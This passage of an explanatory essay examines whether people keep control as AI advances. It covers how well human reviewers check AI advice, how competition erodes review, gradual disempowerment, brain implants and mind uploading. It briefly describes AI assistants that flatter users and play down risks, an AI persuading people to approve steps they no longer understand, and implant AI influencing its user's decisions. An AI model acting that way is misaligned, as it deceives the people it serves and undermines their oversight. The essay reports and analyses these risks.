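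Telling reviewers to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But because correct advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They made the right choice about whether to follow the advice 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed it. Interfaces that showed more about the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

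A company might instead send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. One form of help, called top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the questions the AI had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where the company most needs people's help, the gain was only about 5 points and not statistically significant.

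Most of these participants were strangers doing short tasks for small payments, and a trained reviewer who knows the subject should do better. But a company that measures its reviewers' work may still find that they make the results worse. It would then be reasonable to remove them, even if that left no one who could notice a new kind of error.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

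Review also weakens when there is too much to check, which is how it became a bottleneck at Anthropic. Engineers there now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so one who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code then would need eight hours to read it as carefully now. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it.

To relieve such a bottleneck, the company can only slow down, read less carefully, or let machines do some of the reading. Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. This is a real improvement, because the engineers who wrote that code are among the best in the field. But the same family of models now writes most of the code and checks it, so the writer and reviewer may overlook the same problems. One employee said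 that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Conitzer fears that the same could happen with recursive self-improvement when people only approve each step. They may eventually stop understanding what they are approving, but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

### A fast firm and a careful firm

Suppose two firms make machine parts to order, and each uses an AI system to read customers' drawings and propose prices. Fast Parts sends the offer within an hour. At Careful Parts, an engineer reviews it first, which takes two days. The delay costs Careful Parts an average of $200 per offer, because some customers have bought elsewhere by then, and the engineer's time costs $50. The AI makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of offers, and the engineer catches 80 percent of these mistakes. Each uncaught mistake costs $10,000.

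Review pays for itself when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of delay + cost of the reviewer

Here the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 and the right side is $250, so Careful Parts earns $150 more per offer. The table shows what happens when only one figure changes.

| Change | Review saves | Review costs | Who earns more per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $250 | Careful Parts, by $150 |
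| The AI makes mistakes in only 2 percent of offers | $160 | $250 | Fast Parts, by $90 |
| More rivals answer within an hour, so delay costs $500 | $400 | $550 | Fast Parts, by $150 |
| The engineer catches only 20 percent of mistakes | $100 | $250 | Fast Parts, by $150 |
| The firm pays only $4,000 of the cost of each mistake | $160 | $250 | Fast Parts, by $90 |

If the AI becomes more reliable, dropping the review is efficient. The other changes are more worrying. If more rivals become fast, Careful Parts falls behind even though its engineer is as useful as before. The economy doesn't lose the orders that Careful Parts loses, because another firm fills them. If customers bear most of the damage, review still prevents $400 of harm per offer but saves the firm only $160.

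Rare disasters make the comparison more misleading. Suppose one offer in 10,000 contains a $5 million flaw that review would catch. Review then saves an average of $500 more per offer, enough to make it worthwhile in the first four rows of the table even if nothing else changes. But a firm that makes 1,000 offers a year has a 74 percent chance of going three years without such a flaw. During that time Fast Parts looks better managed, and Careful Parts may go out of business or copy Fast Parts.

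Real firms have more than these two options. For example, they can have people review only their largest offers. A rule that makes every rival wait also removes the penalty for waiting, much as a trading halt does. Where neither applies, competition can lead firms to drop human review even if nobody at either firm wants to give up control.

A competitor can be fast without being fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do part of it.

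### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing power, through a long series of small changes that each seem sensible to whoever makes them.

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them openly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems have also needed people to run them. An employer has to offer wages that people will accept, and a government can't ignore all its taxpayers, officials and soldiers at once. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it. AI that could replace human labour and thinking would weaken both kinds.

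In the economy, people would lose their wages and therefore much of their power as customers, so businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their own needs. Suppose people control 90 percent of an economy and that part grows by 3 percent a year, while the other 10 percent grows by 30 percent a year. After 20 years people are 80 percent richer, but their share has fallen to about 8 percent. They could then be outbid for land or energy, which would turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

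A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less need to keep its citizens prosperous or content. Oil-rich governments that don't depend on taxpayers already show some of this effect. If machines replace soldiers and police, a government no longer has to worry that human forces might refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians could keep their formal powers while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

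Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. If AI systems produce and spread most stories, arguments and advice, harmful ideas could flourish without healthy people to pass them on.

The three systems also affect one another. Money buys political influence, and laws decide who can make money. Fixing one system may therefore only move the problem to another. For example, voters might give the state more power to control AI companies, but then their safety would depend on a state that needs them less and less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

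It is hard to say how far people's usefulness protects them. Rich countries pay pensions to retired people and look after people who will never be able to work, so being needed for labour isn't the only protection. But workers pay for much of this, partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried to keep such programmes going when almost nobody works.

### Owners, voters and loyal assistants

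Tom Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rests on the fact that machines don't currently own anything. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI and other capital. The shrinking 8 percent share in the example above could arise only if something other than people controlled the rest. Davidson expects that even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also still decide which culture sells.

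Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably served their interests. He argues that the AI would warn them in time and that they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

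This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humans own significant capital and that ordinary citizens could lose their influence. If they did, Link 5 would hold for nearly everyone, with other people making the decisions through machines.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership would protect even the owners. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he points out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example is a better warning for people whose wealth is in houses or farmland than for the owners of AI companies, who own the new source of wealth. Power in that case also passed from some people to others, rather than to machines.

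Voters, courts and elected governments would keep their legal authority too, and could in principle reverse any of these changes. Duvenaud's other example is kings, who began with absolute power and became figureheads. The British monarch still approves every new law, but last refused one in 1708. Legal authority protects people only if they can form their own view of what they are signing and refuse without stopping everything.

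Davidson suggests giving everyone an aligned AI that represents their political interests. Someone who can't read a 900-page bill could then learn how it would affect her and have the AI argue against it, which might give her more influence than she has now. Davidson even thinks it could be "a grave mistake" to keep decisions from AI that is wiser and less selfish than people.

For this to work, people have to want honest assistants and be able to act on their advice. In the most convincing opposing case Davidson could construct, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell assistants that flatter their users and play down the risks. People who object use AI less, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Even honest advice may not be enough if nobody can act on it alone. Scientists have warned governments about climate change for decades, but emissions have kept rising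 because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit.

Davidson's last argument, that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, holds as long as the response doesn't depend on the abilities people are losing. A country that notices after 20 years that its officials only sign what AI systems draft would first have to train new officials, and might need AI to do so.

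### How quickly delegation could spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all this to happen slowly, if at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations take decades to absorb a major technology, however fast it improves. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will stay in control and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

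Software is the best evidence that people don't always hand work to machines slowly. Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic in about 15 months. Programmers worldwide saved about a billion sets of changes on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they and their AI tools were saving 275 million a week. But software companies can adopt AI unusually easily, because their work is already digital and they can test the results. Hospitals and courts have to change much more before they can adopt it.

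People may also push back while they still can. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and local opponents have already stopped some data centres.

Many experts expect rapid change, according to *Human Resilience in the Age of AI*, a 2026 survey by Elon University. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82 percent thought AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked about the period in which they expected that change, 56 percent said AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Thirty-one percent expected most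 people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with this, and 32 percent expected the opposite. In their written answers, the experts worried most about a loss of human agency, according to the center's summary, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*.

These figures are the opinions of an unrepresentative group. The center invited more than 4,000 people it had chosen and let them pass the invitation on. Only 386 responded, and about 330 to 360 answered each question. Of those who gave a location, 62 percent were in North America. The center describes the survey as non-scientific. The 56 percent is also hard to interpret because the wording combines influence with control. For example, a weather forecast influences when people hang out their washing without controlling their decision.

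## Merging through brain implants

Link 6 is the claim that only people who merge with machines will keep any influence. Its best-known supporters have different worries. Sam Altman fears a conflict between people and AI, while Elon Musk thinks the connection between them is too slow. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that people can cope with the complexity AI will create without merging. All three include brain-computer interfaces in their arguments, and researchers have tested these in people, so this form of merging is the easiest to check against evidence.

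### The case for merging

Altman's 2017 argument rests on four premises:

1. Somebody will build superhuman AI unless people destroy themselves first.
2. People and this AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one can be.
3. Two species in that position will come into conflict.
4. Merging would put them on one team, whose members care about one another's well-being.

If people don't find a good way to merge, Altman expects them to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

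Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. In 2018 he said that its long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI, because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry per second. His argument assumes, though he doesn't state it, that people think much faster than they can speak or type, since otherwise a faster connection would have nothing more to carry.

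Ball's version, in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, is the most cautious. He expects everyone to soon command the equivalent of a ten-person company of AI workers, then a hundred-person one, then a thousand. Those workers may interact in ways that people can't follow in detail. Ball finds it hard to imagine how people will keep their grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. He thinks earphones or headbands that pick up brain activity might be enough, or even a breakthrough in the design of ordinary software. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let people keep pace, but he thinks they may lose their primacy if they don't try.

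David Chalmers set out a wider range of outcomes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He gave people four options in a world with superintelligent machines:

- **Extinction:** no people are left.
- **Isolation:** people live apart from the machines.
- **Inferiority:** people live among the machines as lesser beings.
- **Integration:** people become superintelligent themselves.

Altman's choice between fading away and merging leaves out isolation and inferiority. Chalmers also prefers integration, because he thinks living as inferiors could make people's lives less significant. But he allows that they might coexist peacefully with the machines and benefit from them. He expects that people who want to match the machines' speed will eventually have to give up their biological brains altogether, in which case an implant could be only a first step.

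### Conflict, shared interests and who gains

Altman's premises about conflict depend on both sides wanting something that only one can have. Difference alone doesn't cause conflict and can even prevent it, as when two species of bird live in the same wood and eat different food. An AI system might still compete with people for land and electricity without any wish to dominate them, because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Making the two sides more alike wouldn't solve that problem, since people fight wars over land despite belonging to one species. Merged people would need electricity too, so they might compete with AI systems more directly than unmerged people do.

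Connecting two minds also doesn't give them the same goals, any more than a telephone call does. If the AI in an implant is a tool without goals, it may help its owner, but it does nothing to prevent a conflict with other AI systems. An AI with goals of its own would have a way into its owner's brain through the implant.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT, considers this a serious risk for devices that both read and stimulate the brain. Some experimental implants for depression already adjust the activity of brain circuits involved in mood. The essay warns that a device that detects and responds to feelings could also influence its user's decisions. Even a device that only reads brain signals needs software to interpret them. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced the company's backing of a brain-interface firm co-founded by Altman. It expects AI to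 "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Ball imagines that such a system might express a user's desires better than the user can. That would be useful if the system were right, but people already accept fluent wrong answers from chatbots, and wrong answers about their own desires may be even harder to reject.

Dependence is a better reason to expect shared interests. An AI that stopped working when its host died would have a reason to keep the host alive. But owners can copy software, and they would probably want a backup, which could let the AI outlast its host. To make merging safe, developers would first have to build AI that reliably served its user's interests. If they could do that, they would have solved much of Altman's problem without brain implants.

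The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises the "one team" idea for assuming that people and machines will keep multiplying without limit. Drawing mostly on science fiction, it suggests that people might instead fuse until few separate minds remain. There is no evidence that this will happen, but the possibility exposes a gap in the "one team" argument, because a single fused mind might have no internal conflicts even though the individuals who joined it had not kept their influence.

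Link 6 also requires that people without implants lose out. Suppose an implant lets a lawyer do 20 percent more work. The first lawyer to get one earns more. Once most lawyers have one, fees fall, and the rest have to get one or accept a lower income. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Ball hopes people will be able to refuse but doubts that markets alone would let them.

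This pressure would arise only if implants gave people an advantage over rivals who used the same AI through a keyboard or microphone. Nobody has shown such an advantage in healthy people, and the trials so far have had a different purpose.

### How an implant reads an attempt to speak

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story in LIFE magazine, describes the operation. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to the muscles. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move, even though the command never reaches the muscles. The electrodes pick up the neurons' electrical pulses, and software learns which patterns go with which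 attempted movements, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by intending to move it.

Speech implants work in a similar way. In a Stanford system from 2023, which *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes, the process has four steps:

1. The patient tries to say a sentence.
2. A computer records activity on 192 channels and divides it into slices of 50 milliseconds.
3. A neural network estimates which speech sound the patient is trying to make in each slice.
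4. A language model finds the sentence that best fits those estimates.

The last step resolves many uncertain sounds. If the network's output could mean that someone wants to eat either a bear or a pear, the language model will choose the pear. Unusual sentences are harder to decode because the language model's predictions help less.

The MIT essay compares such a device to a repaired wire between an intention and an action, and says it leaves the patient's private thoughts untouched. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), by a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presents the boundary between private thought and intended speech as less clear. Speech systems have to distinguish words people mean to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. As devices read more brain activity, they will pick up more words that the user never chose to send.

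The fastest recent results come from people who have lost the ability to speak. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the system had a 125,000-word vocabulary and got 5.8 percent of words wrong. The Stanford system had reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size, but got 23.8 percent wrong. Neuralink hasn't said what kind of test the participant took, and the result may not hold up over months of use. The trial will include about six people and is mainly meant to measure harm from the device or surgery during the first year.

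Other groups have stronger evidence of everyday use. Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, has an implant from the BrainGate trial, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Huxiu's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) reports that he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences. He works full time, and his family can start the system without a researcher present. In a test where he repeated given sentences, the system got 99.2 percent of the words right.

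Harrell averaged about 47 sentences an hour. Like most people, he spends much of his time listening, thinking or doing something else. The implant let him converse and work again, even though it was idle for much of the day.

BrainGate has also tested typing. Participants try to move their fingers as if on a keyboard, and the system works out which keys they mean. One person typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that this participant could still speak. Dictation would therefore have been faster than the implant for most purposes.

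Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to reach many more neurons without pushing electrodes into the brain. It raised $252 million in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes its plan to put proteins into neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more easily. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while current electrodes reach only a few millimetres. The company hasn't said how it would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

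The tracking site BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* page lists no human data from Merge Labs. Another company, Aleph, has made progress on imaging through the skull, and its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. Blood flow increases where neurons are active, so the technique might one day show brain activity too. Aleph estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain. A device that recorded far more of the brain could greatly help medicine, but Musk's argument also depends on people having far more to send.

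### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tried to measure, in bits, how much information people have to send. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely options.

A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, that is ten characters a second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess many letters from the ones before. The typist therefore produces

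2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

The same calculation lets us compare implants with ordinary communication. The Neuralink typing figure comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and the figures for the typist and the presenter come from Zheng and Meister.

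| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Person giving a presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

If the space after each word counts as a character, the Neuralink speech result rises to 7.5 bits a second. Errors reduce the useful rate somewhat, so 6 to 8 bits a second is a fair range. This is remarkable for someone who could not otherwise speak, but a healthy person already does better by typing or speaking.

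The typist's fingers may be the obstacle, as Musk believes. Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from movement, such as blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It takes about 65 bits to specify one of the cube's possible arrangements, so he took in 65 / 5.5, or about 11.8 bits a second, while hardly moving. People who memorise packs of cards reach about 18 bits a second, and those who memorise long strings of ones and zeros reach about 5.

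The senses take in far more. A single light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. People use roughly one part in a hundred million of what their senses collect. They may feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion" and think it arises because people can turn their attention to any one of many things, and mistake that for attending to all of them at once. They predict that Musk's own brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone could carry.

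Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that neural engineering may never get past this limit and that nobody really knows why it exists.

Ten bits a second is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister's table also includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech, partly because the studies counted information differently. The counting method matters less when comparing two rates measured the same way. For example, 75 words a minute is a little less than half of 160, however many bits a word contains.

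A more serious gap is that all these measurements come from what people did or remembered, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never affects behaviour, as Jiang acknowledges. He doubts that it would be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes many precise muscle movements but only one choice. Spinal reflexes, practised movements and the shape of the cube determine the details of the movement. An implant that bypassed the fingers could still be limited by how fast the person makes choices.

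People also have to decide which of their thoughts to express. Someone about to reply to an angry message may think of three answers and send none. A device that transmitted all three would carry more information, but it would not help that person communicate better. Jiang argues that as interfaces improve, the time users need to select and confirm what they mean will become a larger part of the delay.

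Cursor control offers a test of these claims. Healthy people control a mouse at about 8 to 10 bits a second. Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study managed between 1.4 and 3.7, and several Neuralink participants have since passed 10, according to Tesla North. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the record by orders of magnitude, as reported in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. So far, the best results are slightly above those of a healthy hand. Zheng and Meister's limit will look much too low if users reach 100 bits a second on the same kind of task, but Musk's premise will look wrong if better implants keep levelling off near 10.

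Even if the estimate is far too low, a faster connection would not let people keep up. Suppose an AI system writes 100 words a second. By the count used above, that is 500 bits a second, or 50 times the typist's rate. If people could express 100 bits a second, a thousand copies of the system would still produce 5,000 times as much as one person.

### Paradromics's reply

The most detailed reply to Zheng and Meister comes from Paradromics, a company that makes high-data-rate implants. In September 2026 it announced that its first participant had used one to talk to her grandchildren on the telephone in words she chose herself. Paradromics has a commercial interest in the question, because it would have less to sell if customers decided that a few bits a second were enough, but some of its objections are good.

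An implant may need to record a great deal of brain activity to work out one word. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares it to a roadside camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Paradromics reports that its device can collect more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. That rate describes what the device can collect, not how fast a person can choose what to say.

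Angle also argues that people want more from life than completed tasks. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball to the left if a picture shows a cat and to the right if it shows a dog. The decision takes one bit of information. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun. Zheng and Meister suggest that blind people could use a computer that describes the scene aloud, and that many paralysed people could direct machines by voice. Angle agrees that such tools are useful now, but a description of a child's face is a poor substitute for seeing it. Zheng and Meister's suggestion also has a practical advantage, since the companies that sold early retinal implants went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes.

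The company's estimate for movement is less convincing. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions, and records them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is the information needed to describe every posture if all the joints moved independently and unpredictably. But someone walking to the kitchen doesn't choose each knee angle separately. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* goes too far when it suggests that people limited to 10 bits a second of conscious decisions couldn't manage simple daily tasks. The company is counting the movements that carry out the decisions Zheng and Meister count.

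Angle's objections are about restoring sight, movement and enjoyment, so they give little support to link 6. Although he makes high-bandwidth implants, he largely agrees with the academic critics of Musk's central claim. He accepts that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 to 50 bits a second, and thinks this seems to upend the hope that a faster connection would let people transcend their limits.

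This weakens Ball's argument less than Musk's, because people can direct a large organisation with very few words. When a chief executive says "close the Leeds office", hundreds of people may spend months carrying out the order. The instruction can be short because the staff already know what the office is, who works there and what the law requires. AI workers that understood the context could do as much with a short instruction. But the executive could give it through a microphone instead of an implant, and a faster connection wouldn't show whether closing the office was a good idea.

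An implant might instead put knowledge into the brain. Stimulation may help people learn faster, but Jiang sees no easy way to transfer a physical skill. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and muscles, so copying her brain activity into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether a device could transfer factual knowledge. David Deutsch's proposal to add memory and speed to the brain goes further than reading or stimulating it. If the added hardware did most of the thinking, the merged person might keep up with machines, but the biological brain might contribute very little.

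### What the human half adds

Any merged person would start as a human brain working with a machine. People now work with AI through screens and keyboards rather than implants, but studying these pairs can show whether the human improves the result.

Chess once seemed to show that people could add something to a computer's play. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill in working with the machines. Since then chess programs have improved so much that people can rarely correct them. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw. The players may still contribute something that these results don't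 reveal, because chess may be a draw when neither side makes a mistake. But the history of chess shows that a partnership can lose its advantage within a couple of decades as the machine improves.

The best-known review of the wider evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Pairs of a human and an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pairs 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pairs 90 percent. Across the review, pairs tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did better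 on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved making a decision.

Those experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so the averages are now history. The pattern still matters, because AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. A simple condition explains why this makes it harder to be a useful partner. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person overrides a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *w* of its right ones, and each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The pair does better than the AI alone only if

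(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

In the experiment from the previous section in which people's overrides were mostly mistakes, *a* was 0.75, *c* was 0.39 and *w* was 0.28, so the left side is about 0.10 and the right side is 0.21. For their overrides to help, participants would have had to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. They were only about 1.4 times as likely. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time, they would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

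An implant that let people respond faster would not change that ratio. It might make things worse, because a person who can approve a suggestion by thinking "yes" has less time to notice a problem.

Research offers more encouraging cases. Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved Claude's 3SUM method, and OpenAI's agents still need human help on longer tasks. People contributed in these cases because they knew the subject and had time to think, and they did so without implants. These examples don't show how long that advantage will last.

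Ball suggests that people might contribute tacit knowledge, which they use but can't write down. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. A device that read her brain might let an AI use that knowledge. But if the AI then learned to recognise the signs itself, the hospital might no longer need the nurse for that judgement. Jiang's account of physical skills suggests that some knowledge will be hard to separate from the person who has it, because it depends on a particular body.

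A person also knows what she wants. Even the best travel agent needs a customer to say whether she would rather go to the mountains or the sea. Her answer takes only a few bits of information, and it matters even if she knows nothing about hotels. She can contribute this way without being faster or more intelligent than the machine, but it gives her influence only if the machine acts on her choice.

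Chalmers's integration requires much more than that, since people would have to become as capable as the machines. With an implant that reads choices at 10 bits a second, a biological brain still makes the choices. To think at machine speed, people would have to replace the brain as well, which is the aim of uploading.

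## Mind uploading under competition

An uploaded mind would run as a program on the same kind of hardware as the AI systems competing with it. Its owner could speed it up, copy it and keep backups, none of which is possible with a brain that has an implant. This makes uploading the most promising form of merging for link 6. But it would preserve a person's influence only if that person survived the transfer and could keep up with machines that had never been human.

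### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

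Emulating a particular brain involves three kinds of work:

1. **Recording.** Researchers measure the activity of individual neurons in the living brain to learn how they respond.
2. **Mapping.** After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
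3. **Modelling.** They build a program from the wiring and the recordings, connect it to a virtual or robotic body, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

The wiring alone isn't enough, because electron microscope images show which neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. The table, based on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far researchers had got by 2025.

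| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80 percent of the brain, too slowly to catch single pulses |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million, 1 percent of the brain |
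| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

Mapping brains is getting cheaper, largely thanks to AI. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and correcting the traced neurons another $7 to $21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging. The full cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

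Recording neural activity is harder, because researchers have to do it while the brain is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to work out from the brain's structure how most neurons behave, and nobody can do this reliably yet. Learning to do it requires structural data and activity recordings from the same animal, and such datasets are very rare. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a preliminary one for a single larval zebrafish.

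Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to mind uploading. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), on a Chinese supercomputer. But the model doesn't contain anyone's mind. Brain scans determined how many neurons each region had and how likely two regions were to connect, while the program set the strength of each connection at random. The connections also never changed, so the model could not learn. To save memory, the software can regenerate connections from random numbers instead of storing them, which wouldn't work if they held somebody's memories.

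In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems presented a virtual fruit fly with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Viral posts called it an upload. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that Eon had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body, and that the brain seemed to control the body without a modelled spinal cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* argues that even supporters of emulation want agreed tests of success before anyone makes such claims.

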